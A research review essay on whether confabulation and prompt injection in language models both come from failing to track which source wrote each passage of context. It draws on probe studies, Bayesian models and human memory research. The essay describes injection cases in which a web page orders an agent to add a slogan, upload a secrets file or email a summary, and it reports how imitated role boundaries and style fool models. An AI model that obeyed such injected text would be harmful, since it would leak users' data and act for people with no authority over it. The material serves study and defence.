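# Confabulation, prompt injection and undifferentiated context in language models

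## Two failures and the idea of a common cause

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts which short unit of text is likely to come next. It repeats this step to write answers, computer code and commands to other software. Two faults have persisted as these programs have come into everyday use. The models state invented things as fact, such as the title of a book that nobody wrote, and they follow commands in documents they were only meant to read. One hypothesis is that both faults have the same cause, although the first looks like a problem of truthfulness and the second like one of computer security. Under this hypothesis, the model weighs all the text in front of it as evidence and does not track where each piece came from.

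### One stream of text

A user sees a chat as separate turns, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the model receives it as one continuous string. The string contains the system prompt, in which the operator of a service sets standing instructions; the user's messages; whatever the model's tools have returned, such as search results or web pages; and the model's own earlier reasoning and answers. Software splits all this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text before the next token is the model's context. Apart from the context, the model has only its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model writes its next answer as if that exchange had never happened. If someone rewrites one of the model's earlier answers, the model continues from the rewritten version.

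To give this string some structure, the software inserts role tags, special tokens that mark which channel the following text belongs to. The usual roles are system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's visible answers) and tool. Users of a hosted service normally cannot forge a tag, because the software can break the characters they type into ordinary tokens that lack the tag's special status. Developers train models to follow text in the user role as a command, to treat text in the tool role as information, and to rank the system role above both.

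The tags began as a formatting trick. In 2020 GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might respond to a sum by writing another sum, because it just continued the text. People got it to answer by labelling lines as the user's or the assistant's, since its training data included dialogues laid out that way. ChatGPT turned those typed labels into tags in 2022. The tool role came later, for the results of simple function calls. Agents (models that act in several steps by using software tools) now receive everything from the outside world through it.

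A tag is therefore just another token in the same stream, and it affects how the model processes the text after it only in ways the model has learned. Tags are also coarse. A web page may contain an article, a reader's comment and an advertisement, but all three arrive inside one block of tool text.

### Confabulation and prompt injection

A language model confabulates when it states invented content as fact. Most papers call this hallucination, but in people a hallucination is a false perception. Confabulation is the closer match because in neuropsychiatry it means a false memory that the patient, usually someone with brain damage, believes to be true.

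Confabulation comes in two forms. In closed-book fabrication, nothing in the context suggested the false content. For example, a user asks when a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, and the model makes up an exact date. In context-induced fabrication, the false content follows from a false premise, document or earlier statement. The user asks why the same botanist quarrelled with Darwin, and the model supplies a reason even though they never quarrelled. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) gives a purer case, in which the prompt refers the model to a section that does not exist. Models responded as if the section were there, which the paper compares to provoked confabulation in patients, where an interviewer's question prompts a false memory. The first form can lead to the second, because an invented birth date becomes part of the context once the model has written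 it, and the next paragraph may build on it.

Prompt injection is text from a source without authority that a model obeys as if its user or operator had written it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about garden sheds, and the page ends with an instruction for any AI system to close its summary with the slogan "Buy timber, not steel". If the agent adds the slogan, it has obeyed the page's author, who had no authority to instruct it. The slogan is harmless, but the same method can be used to try to steal data. Ye and colleagues gave a coding agent access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload the file to an outside site.

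Researchers measure vulnerability to prompt injection by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. The rate depends heavily on who attacks. According to Ye and colleagues, skilled people reached rates near 100% against the leading models of late 2025 by rephrasing their attacks until one worked. The same models scored almost perfectly on standard benchmarks, which use fixed attacks. Ye and colleagues also cite a paper from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and they expect adaptive human attackers to do better.

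### The undifferentiated-context hypothesis

The undifferentiated-context hypothesis is that a language model weighs all the text in its context as evidence for what should come next, without tracking the source of each piece. Such a model would give a sentence the same weight whether it came from the user, a stranger's web page or the model itself. According to the hypothesis, this one deficiency causes both confabulation and prompt injection.

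If both failures occur because models lose track of sources, an agent would take a command on a web page as evidence of what the user wants and carry it out. A model would take the false premise in a question as evidence that the quarrel with Darwin happened, and explain the quarrel. It would also take its own guess from two sentences ago as an established fact. This explanation is attractive partly because a single defect would account for two serious failures that otherwise need separate explanations. It also has a practical appeal, because marking sources better and training models to take the marks into account ought to reduce invented facts and obeyed injections at the same time.

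The common-cause hypothesis fits closed-book fabrication badly, because the context before the first invented date contains no misleading source for the model to confuse with anything else. The hypothesis can explain why a model elaborates on its own guess, but it needs some further step to explain why the model made the guess.

The second difficulty concerns the word "undifferentiated". Ye and colleagues argue for something close to the prompt-injection half of the hypothesis, and they do not extend their argument to invented facts. But on their account a model does sort text by source, though badly, because it relies on how a passage sounds as well as on the tag. Mistaking a web page for the user is a different defect from drawing no distinction between them, and needs a different repair.

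### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone often cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so many of the relevant studies examine activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. Activations contain what the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a token from the model's activations. If *h* is the list of activations for one token, the probe computes a weighted sum *w·h + b* and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that the token is in the user role. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples for which they know the right answer.

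Users mostly ask questions and give instructions, so a probe fitted on real conversations might learn to detect questions instead of roles. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking hundreds of neutral snippets from the web, such as "Beginners BBQ Class!", and wrapping a copy of each in every role tag. The copies differed only in their tags, so the probe had to rely on the tags' effects to tell them apart. They fitted the probe on activations from the middle layers, leaving out the tag tokens. The method works only if a weighted sum of the activations can separate the roles. Every model they tested separated user from assistant text strongly. Fewer did so for reasoning, though gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, separated all the roles well.

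A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use activation steering. They add a chosen direction *v*, scaled by a strength *β*, to the activations, so that the model continues its computation from *h + βv* instead of *h*, and see whether its behaviour changes.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) shows why steering results need careful controls. The experimenters planted a concept in the activations of a model that handles images and text, then tested whether the model would report the concept as a thought or as something in the picture. Under one wording of the prompt, the model reported no planted concepts. When an extra direction was added at a strength of 0.2, it reported them in 80% of trials and gave what the paper counts as a clean report of the right concept in 38.7%. Under another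 wording, the same direction mostly produced false alarms, at a rate of 83%, with reported thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". An added direction can make a model more likely to say yes without making it better at detecting what was planted.

### Source monitoring in human memory

The idea that losing track of where information came from produces false beliefs comes from the psychology of memory. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced reality monitoring, the process by which people distinguish memories of what they perceived from memories of what they thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a wider framework for how people judge where a memory came from, such as a dream, a newspaper or a particular speaker.

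Its central claim is that memories carry no label naming their source, so people infer the source from a memory's features. Memories of perceived events tend to hold more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. Johnson and Mitchell, in their encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, add that most such judgements are quick and rough, and that people reason more slowly when a mistake would matter. Because the features of different sources overlap, the process that produces correct judgements also produces some errors. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time. Witnesses sometimes remember a detail as part of the event they saw when it actually came from an interviewer.

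In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of inference directly. They gave 45 healthy adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for the participant to supply. Participants then had to say whether they had perceived or imagined the second word. They were worse at identifying imagined words when the pairs had come through headphones than when they had appeared on a screen, which is what the framework predicts if inner speech resembles heard speech more than print. They also mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is part of the research that has examined the same question in language models.

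If Ye and colleagues are right, a model infers the role of a passage from its features, much as a person infers the source of a memory. But unlike a human memory, a model's context contains explicit tags, so it is unclear why these would fail to settle the passage's role.

Source monitoring also offers a human version of the common cause, linking making things up with accepting them from others. Arnould's *source monitoring framework*, an entry in an online vocabulary of memory research, lists both the misinformation effect, in which people absorb false details from outside, and the forced confabulation effect among the phenomena that the framework is meant to explain.

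### Do confabulation and suggestibility go together in people?

The human case suggests the hypothesis about models but does not support it. If one weakness caused both errors in people, those who confabulate more should also be easier to mislead, but the association is weak and inconsistent.

Most of the data come from the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed to assess witnesses and suspects. The examiner reads out a story, and the participant recalls it. Details that the participant adds or distorts count as confabulation. The examiner then asks twenty questions, fifteen of them leading. The Yield score is the number of leading questions the participant accepts. Regardless of how well the participant did, the examiner says that there were mistakes and asks the questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers the participant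 changes. In a later extension, participants recall the story again after a week, and any content from the leading questions that appears in their recall counts as delayed suggestibility.

*The relationship of confabulation to the memory, intelligence, suggestibility and personality of prison inmates* (Gudjonsson and Sigurdsson, 1996) found that confabulation correlated "very poorly" with the other measures among 255 Icelandic prisoners. The one positive association was with Shift, which has more to do with yielding to pressure than with accepting false information. Results from psychiatric patients are mixed. *Confabulation among forensic inpatients* (Smith and Gudjonsson, 1995) found more confabulation in the more suggestible of 32 patients. *The Relationship of Mental Disorder to Suggestibility and Confabulation Among Forensic Inpatients* (Smith and Gudjonsson, 1995), also with 32 patients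 and possibly the same ones, included a reality-monitoring task. Scores on the task did not correlate with confabulation, although Smith and Gudjonsson had predicted a correlation. This second result bears more directly on the common cause because the task measures the supposed weakness itself, but 32 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

Recent studies with larger samples found weak associations between confabulation and suggestibility. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to … suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) tested 229 Italian adults. With age, sex and recall held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in confabulation was associated with an increase of 0.06 standard deviations in Yield, which was not statistically significant, and 0.15 in delayed suggestibility, which was. *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility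 Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* (2026), by the same researchers, tested 204 children. Delayed suggestibility correlated at 0.25 with confabulation in the recall a week later, or about 6% of shared variance, but did not correlate significantly with confabulation in the first recall.

The adult study also shows that people can accept a suggestion without confusing its source. Compliance, a self-reported tendency to go along with others, correlated at 0.25 with the first Yield score and 0.35 with the second, but not with delayed suggestibility. Some participants evidently agreed with the examiner without coming to remember the false detail. An agent that obeys a web page might likewise do so because training has made it generally compliant with instructions. The wider literature on false memory does not support a single cause either. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility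 to the misinformation effect?*, a systematic review, describes the different kinds of false memory as very weakly correlated and probably produced by separate mechanisms.

Human hallucinations were supposed to be the clearest result of failed reality monitoring, with patients mistaking their own inner speech for an outside voice. Some clinical evidence fits this account. In *Is it inside my head?*, 23 patients with schizophrenia were worse than 24 healthy people at recognising imagined words as imagined. An earlier meta-analysis had found medium to large associations between hallucinations and performance on similar tasks, but *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* points out that its median clinical study had 30 participants, enough for a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation were around 0.70.

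Outside the clinic, studies have mostly not found the association. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, screened 677 adults and chose 47 by their proneness to hallucinations. The hallucination-prone participants were not impaired in reality monitoring and were no more likely to attribute their own thoughts to the outside world. A second experiment, with 124 people, found nothing unusual in how hallucination-prone participants distinguished between kinds of self-generated information. *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, a preregistered study of 1,394 people, found no association between such experiences and source memory, though people who reported more of them raised more false alarms when trying to detect a faint signal. *Continuities and Discontinuities in the Cognitive Mechanisms Associated With Clinical and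 Nonclinical Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* reports no difference in source memory between controls and people who hear voices, with or without a clinical diagnosis, and raises the possibility that the deficit appears only in patients with long histories of psychosis.

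## What a model that ignored sources would do

Evidence from humans doesn't settle the question for models, and the hypothesis is still too vague to test, because almost any mistake could be explained as losing track of a source. A testable version has to state how much each passage should change a model's answer, and how much it would change the answer of a model that ignored who wrote it.

### A weight for each source

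Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The odds for B are the probability of B divided by the probability of A, so a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1:9. Each passage in the context has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the passage would be to appear if B were true than if A were. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of each passage in turn. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition, and each source can then have its own weight *w*:

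log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ *w*(source) × log likelihood ratio

The sum runs over all the passages in the context. The prior odds come from the model's parametric knowledge (what it can recall from training), and the posterior odds are the odds after reading. A weight of 1 means the model takes a passage at face value, a weight of 0 means it ignores the passage, and a negative weight means it counts the passage as evidence for the opposite. A source-blind model has *w* = 1 for every passage.

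A model ignores sources if it gives every passage the same weight, whether that weight is 1 or 0.6. At 0.6 the model would be more cautious, but a stranger's web page would still influence it as much as the same words from its user. The test is whether the weight changes when the same words come from a different source.

A single weight is a simplification, because strictly a source's reliability belongs inside the likelihood ratio. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, works this out for evidence that reaches a court through a witness, where the ratio has to account for reports of things that never happened. The paper divides the probability of a false report by the probability of an accurate one and calls the result a kind of "lie factor". Testimony is as strong as the evidence itself when this factor is 0 and has no evidential value when it is 1.

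Adding up passages also assumes that the sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* makes this assumption explicit in its model of partly reliable sources, where each report depends only on the fact it concerns and not on the other reports. Three web pages that copied one another violate the assumption, and a model that kept track of where text came from would count them as roughly one source.

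### Two worked examples

In an example with made-up numbers, a model's training favours A over B by 9 to 1, and its context contains three passages supporting B, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that ignores sources multiplies the 1:9 odds for B by 4 three times and gets 64:9, a probability of 0.88. If two of the passages are anonymous forum posts that deserve a weight of 0.25, a model that applies those weights multiplies the odds by only 4^0.25, about 1.41, for each post. The odds for B are then 8:9, a probability of 0.47, so the model still slightly favours A.

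For a command, the two possibilities are that the user wants it carried out or that they do not. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the odds are 19:1 that they want only a summary. The page contains an order to email the summary to someone else. If the user wrote that order, it is 50 times more likely to appear when they want the email sent than when they do not. If anyone else wrote it, it is equally likely in both cases, because a stranger's order is no evidence of what the user wants.

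A model that ignores sources applies the ratio of 50 and calculates a probability of 0.72 that it should send the email. A model that assigns a 2% chance that the user wrote the line averages the two ratios (0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.98) and gets a probability of 0.09. Strictly, the 2% is the chance that the user wrote the line, assuming the user wants only a summary. A model that mistakenly puts that chance at 80% gets 0.68. In the formula, 2% corresponds to a weight of 0.17 and 80% to a weight of 0.94.

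A model that ignores sources follows injected instructions at almost the same rate as one that distinguishes between authors but misidentifies them, so counting successful attacks cannot show which kind of model is being tested.

The examples also show that the idea of a common cause is incomplete. A good encyclopedia deserves a weight near 1 on the date of a battle and 0 on whether the user wants an email sent. Both judgements require working out who wrote a passage, but the model must then assess facts by the source's reliability and commands by its authority. It could identify every author correctly and still get either assessment wrong.

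### How Bayesian are language models?

The formula is useful only if models update in roughly this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to think they do. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues assumed that each training document follows a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far, and the examples in a prompt then serve as evidence about which concept applies. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as examples accumulate, if the right concept is distinct enough from the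 alternatives.

The proof assumes that the model has fitted its training distribution exactly and that a single concept generates each document, which leaves no obvious place for several authors who deserve different levels of trust. But real training text is full of dialogues, quotations and forum threads, where knowing who is speaking helps to predict the next words. Training a model to predict text therefore does not naturally lead it to ignore sources, and may well make it less likely to do so.

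Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an equation of this form to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They showed the model up to 128 answers in a chosen character, such as a narcissist, then asked whether it would make various statements. The log odds of an answer in character rose with the number of examples, *N*, as *N* to the power 1 − α, so each example added less than the one before. Activation steering added a constant to the log odds, as a change in the prior would. The fitted equation predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

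This is good evidence for adding up log odds, at least for averages over many yes-or-no questions in small models. Later examples had less effect even though all the examples had the same kind of source, so a weight below 1 does not necessarily mean that a model treats a source as unreliable.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes concluded that it is not. They gave models data whose order carried no information and had the models generate further data points. A Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same on average, because its own output contains nothing new. In some settings, the predictions of models from the Llama 2 to GPT-4 generation drifted over long runs. Later work suggests that more capable models come closer to Bayesian updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the updates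 expected under Bayes' theorem with those observed in five model families and found closer agreement in larger and more capable models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models without a reasoning step diverged from the correct probabilities after a few experiments, and reasoning strongly reduced the error.

Two further departures could be mistaken for a failure to track sources. One comes from the form of the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails, and then measured how much new tosses shifted the resulting estimate. A Bayesian would give either form the weight of 64 observations, but the models gave the list the weight of 20 to 53 and the count the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models did no better, across a range of 8 billion to 397 billion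 parameters. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, both forms had the weight of 58 to 67 observations. An experiment that compares a tool's terse output with a user's chatty sentence may therefore mistake an effect of form for an effect of source.

The other departure is to give the prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that nine models doing arithmetic gave their own prior log odds a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65 when someone proposed an answer, where Bayes' rule requires 1. If the prior has a weight of 0.4 in the example about facts, the probability of B rises from 0.47 to 0.77, even with the forum posts correctly discounted. Such a model looks credulous because it gives its own knowledge too little weight.

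### Do the weights differ between sources?

Researchers can estimate the weights by keeping a claim fixed and changing only who makes it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. In three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, a professor's hint raised the log odds of the suggested answer more than a friend's or a dog's did, and the friend's and dog's hints had nearly equal effects.

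Two of the models were also told how often a source was right. With four options and accuracy *r*, Bayes' rule gives a shift of log(3*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is zero at 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. Both models moved towards the hint even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in the Qwen model and 0.40 in the Gemma model.

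Larger models also distinguish between sources when the prompt makes the difference plain. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families adopted a false claim more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. Wording alone can also have an effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) presented the same sentence as something the model had learned or as something "someone said", and hearsay moved the reported probabilities less in 13 of 15 configurations. But models may not distinguish between sources when they have to judge reliability themselves. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) attributed claims to real news sites and left 13 mostly older models to judge the sites. The models were close to chance at updating more for the reliable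 ones.

Strictly equal weights are therefore ruled out for many models, but it is still plausible that the weights differ too little or follow the wrong cues.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for treating a pattern of activations as a representation. The pattern must carry information about something, and the system must use that information in its task. Harding also holds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. The claim that a model fails to track sources can mean that it fails to meet any of these conditions.

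In the most literal case, the model might have no representation of a text's source. Once it had read past a role tag, nothing in its activations would distinguish a web page from a user's message. This is undifferentiated context in the full sense, and it corresponds to the probability of 0.72 in the example about commands.

Another possibility is that the model represents the source but infers it from cues that anyone can imitate, which corresponds to the mistaken 80%. Ye and colleagues hold this view of prompt injection. Kawada and Kellis add that if the same text could have come from either of two origins, no reader can tell which from the text alone, so anyone able to write that text receives any extra trust given to the better origin. This limit doesn't apply to genuine role tags, because outsiders cannot write them, so a model fooled by tone is giving too little weight to a reliable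 cue.

Finally, the model might represent the source correctly but not use that information when it acts. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports a suggestive result from Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap for facts. On some logic problems, models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, but adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. Both results show that a model can recognise something and still not act on it, though neither is specifically about sources, since a model can notice that a command is risky without knowing who wrote it.

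Ye and colleagues point out that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model misperceives a role or perceives it and ignores the ranking of roles. But the three versions make different predictions about other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | No representation of the source | Source inferred from imitable cues | Source represented but not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Cannot tell which tag surrounds identical text | Read forged text as the role it imitates | Read the true source even when an attack succeeds |
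| Interventions on the source signal | Find no signal to change | Change whether the model obeys or accepts the text | Change what the model reports about the source, but not what it does |
| Correlation across models | None due to source tracking, if every model lacks it | Models that misread sources more often show more of both failures | Only if facts and commands depend on the same unused link |
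| Remedies | Supply source information in a form the model can learn | Train on text whose style contradicts its tag | Train the action itself, or restrict it from outside the model |

### Reading the evidence

Ye and colleagues' role probes can separate user text from assistant text, which counts against the most literal version of the claim that models ignore sources. Models may still ignore finer distinctions that no tag marks, such as those within a single web page.

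To choose between the other two versions, a researcher has to test whether the successful attacks are those whose text the probe assigns to the wrong role. They should be if the model relies on cues that an attacker can imitate. If the model has the right source but does not use it, the probe's reading should not predict which attacks succeed.

Gupta and Tembey compared several internal signals in this way on two open-weight models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation from harmless prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a classifier trained to detect injections scored 0.90 on failed attacks and 0.64 on successful ones. A measure of how much the text resembled the system role scored 0.82 on successful attacks and 0.63 on failed ones, which supports the explanation that the model relies on cues that can be imitated. On Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, the gap on the same measure was much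 smaller, with 0.80 on successful attacks and 0.76 on failed ones.

Interventions on the source signal can easily change the wrong term of the formula. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering acts like a change in the prior, which shifts the odds whatever the context contains. Suppose that steering lowers the source-blind model's probability of sending the email from 0.72 to 0.09 by making it less likely to send emails in general. The probability then falls just as far when the user wrote the order. A change in *w*(source) would make the model less likely to obey the web page without affecting whether it obeys the user.

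To support the common-cause explanation, the same intervention must also change how far the model accepts false statements from that source. If it changed only how far the model obeys the source, it would support only a theory of prompt injection. A null result is harder to interpret because the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or layer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one or a few layers.

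Comparisons across models can mislead in a different way. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Both rates are higher for Sonnet, but as the researchers note, this could simply mean that Sonnet changes its first answer more readily. They then varied the instructions and steering within each model, which keeps that difference fixed, and the two rates still fell together, with correlations of 0.87 in frontier models and 0.90 in open-weight ones.

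A general readiness to update is a rival explanation to the undifferentiated-context hypothesis. A model that changes its answer easily will accept more false premises and may obey more injected commands, even if it identifies every source correctly. A correlation between the two failures would support undifferentiated context as their common cause only if it remained after controlling for that readiness and for general ability, which researchers do with partial correlation.

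Remedies provide a further test because some should work only for particular causes. More reliable source marks in the context would help a model that lacks the information or relies on cues that can be imitated, once it had been trained to use them. They would do little for a model that already has the right source but acts against it. An outside check that blocks unauthorised emails would work in every case, so its success would not help identify the cause. If a new way of marking sources reduced injections but not context-induced fabrication, that would be direct evidence against a shared cause, provided that training had covered both facts and commands.

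### When there is no passage to blame

The formula also shows why closed-book fabrication is hard to explain with this hypothesis. When no passage in the context favours one answer over another, the sum is zero, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds whatever the weights are. A source-blind model and a model with perfect source tracking would therefore give the same invented birth date for the minor botanist.

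In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain how such errors can occur even without a misleading passage. They argue that errors arise in training wherever a model cannot distinguish false statements from facts, and persist because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

A defender of the hypothesis might count the question itself as a passage. Someone who asks when the botanist was born implies that the date is on record, and a model that gives this implication too much weight may answer when it should admit ignorance. But nothing in the question points to 1824 rather than 1831, so it cannot explain which date the model produces. Correctly identifying the user as the source of the question would also not remove the pressure to answer.

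The model's own earlier words are a better candidate. If its prior gives 1824 a probability of 20%, and it writes that date and later treats its own sentence as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability rises to 50%, and after a second mention to 80%. The model should give the sentence no weight, because it contains nothing that the model did not already have. Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucinations" for predictions that change on average when a model queries itself. Their test does not quite fit this case, because a model could treat each of its guesses as fact and still pass if the shifts in different directions cancelled out over many runs. This mechanism also starts only after the model has first invented something.

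The hypothesis could explain the first invention only if "source" included the model's memory. A model may be unable to tell whether a date comes from something it learned about this botanist or from a general sense of when nineteenth-century botanists were born. Psychologists would call this a failure of source monitoring. But the confusion would lie in the model's weights, so marking the context would not fix it.

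## How models infer who is speaking

To choose between the three versions of the hypothesis, researchers need to know what role a model assigns to a passage and which cues it uses. Ye and colleagues measured this in a 2026 paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their results support their view that models rely mainly on how a passage sounds. The measurements have mostly held up, but researchers still disagree about whether misreading a passage's role causes a model to obey instructions in the passage.

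### How the probes are built

Ye and colleagues trained the role probes on copies of the same text in different tags. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large web collections and put each passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, for a total of about 1.28 million tokens. A token's distance from the start could also have indicated its role, because many models place their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the answer. To equalise the distances, they put random filler in front of the other copies.

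With five roles, the probe computes a number *s* for each role, a weighted sum of the token's activations plus a constant. It then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(user) = exp(*s*(user)) / Σ exp(*s*(role))

The sum runs over all the roles. A passage's user score, which Ye and colleagues call "Userness", is the average of P(user) over the passage. Scores for the other roles are calculated the same way.

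Before using a probe, the researchers checked that it could recognise the tags around new web text and the roles in real conversations, a kind of text it had not been trained on. A probe that responded only to style would also pass the conversation check, because the style of each turn in a real conversation matches its tag.

### When style and tag conflict

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation in which gpt-oss-20b advised a user on growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, the user's messages 74% as user text, and the answers 96% as assistant text. The researchers then deleted every tag. The scores changed little, to 82%, 75% and 92%, though they should have collapsed if the probes had responded only to tags. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in one pair of user tags. The reasoning still scored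 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text, and the answers scored 92% as assistant text and 1% as user text.

A probe fitted only on tags also responds to some untagged text, because its weights point in the direction in which a tag pushes the model's activations, and a certain style of writing can push them the same way. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the tag and the style activate. But they note that the result shows only that the two effects overlap along the direction the probe reads. The model could still record the tag separately in a direction the probe ignores.

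They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The users' messages came from two public collections, and each model wrote its own answers. They then wrapped everything in tool tags to imitate an agent reading a web page. If models identified the speaker by the tags, the user score of the users' messages should have fallen to about zero.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
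|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Inside the same tool tags, the users' messages kept user scores of 76% to 88%, and the models' own answers kept assistant scores of 85% to 98%. The tags lowered the user score by 3 to 12 percentage points and raised the tool score from at most 5% to between 9% and 20%. But when style and tags conflicted, style affected the scores much more.

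Tags can still influence behaviour. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that in three of four open-weight model families, genuine role markers carry a good deal more authority than their visible text alone.

### Position as a cue for the system role

Position seems to be the decisive cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the start had a system score near 100%, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system prompt scored only about 5%. They suggest that this is why models neglect the later parts of long system prompts, and why swapping text between system and user tags often leaves behaviour unchanged. They tested this on only one model and warn that developers train models on system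 prompts in very different ways.

Behavioural tests confirm how much models differ here. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of contradictory instructions, on matters such as format and tense. One instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message or, for comparison, both were in the user's message. Moving an instruction to the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it, including Gemma-4-31B (by 45 percentage points) and gpt-oss-20b (by 20). Three others, including two Llama models, became less likely to follow it, and the remaining two hardly changed. The system role therefore does carry authority in gpt-oss-20b when the system prompt is in its usual place at the start, even though the tag had almost no effect on the probe's reading later in the context.

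In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that framing an instruction in terms of authority, expertise or consensus influenced models more than the system and user roles did.

### Why models learn cues that outsiders can imitate

Each message begins with a special token that outsiders cannot write, followed by the name of the role. The correct rule for identifying a role is just to look back to the latest such token and read the name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) can follow this rule with only two layers.

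In the construction, the setting η controls how much weight the model gives to ordinary text that resembles a message boundary. At η = 0 the model always identifies the true role, and at η = 1 an imitation boundary can mislead it. Every value of η produces the same output on conversations without imitation boundaries, so ordinary training data doesn't favor the secure rule over an insecure one. Such data also does little to discourage a model from inferring roles from style, because users nearly always sound like users in ordinary conversations.

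Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly whether a passage in a conversation had come from a tool. In one condition, the passage's wording was misleading. In the other, the passage was random web text, whose wording gave no information about its source, but it contained imitation boundaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording than with imitation boundaries. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no mistakes with misleading wording but did make them with imitation boundaries. The results depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. Still, style cannot be the only cue, although some of Ye and colleagues' statements suggest that it is.

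Training a model against one cue did not teach it the correct rule. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, initially gave the wrong answer every time, both on misleading wording and on imitations of its message format. After fine-tuning on misleading wording, it answered all new examples of that kind correctly but still failed on every imitation. When fine-tuned on imitations instead, it answered all new imitations correctly but failed on every example of misleading wording.

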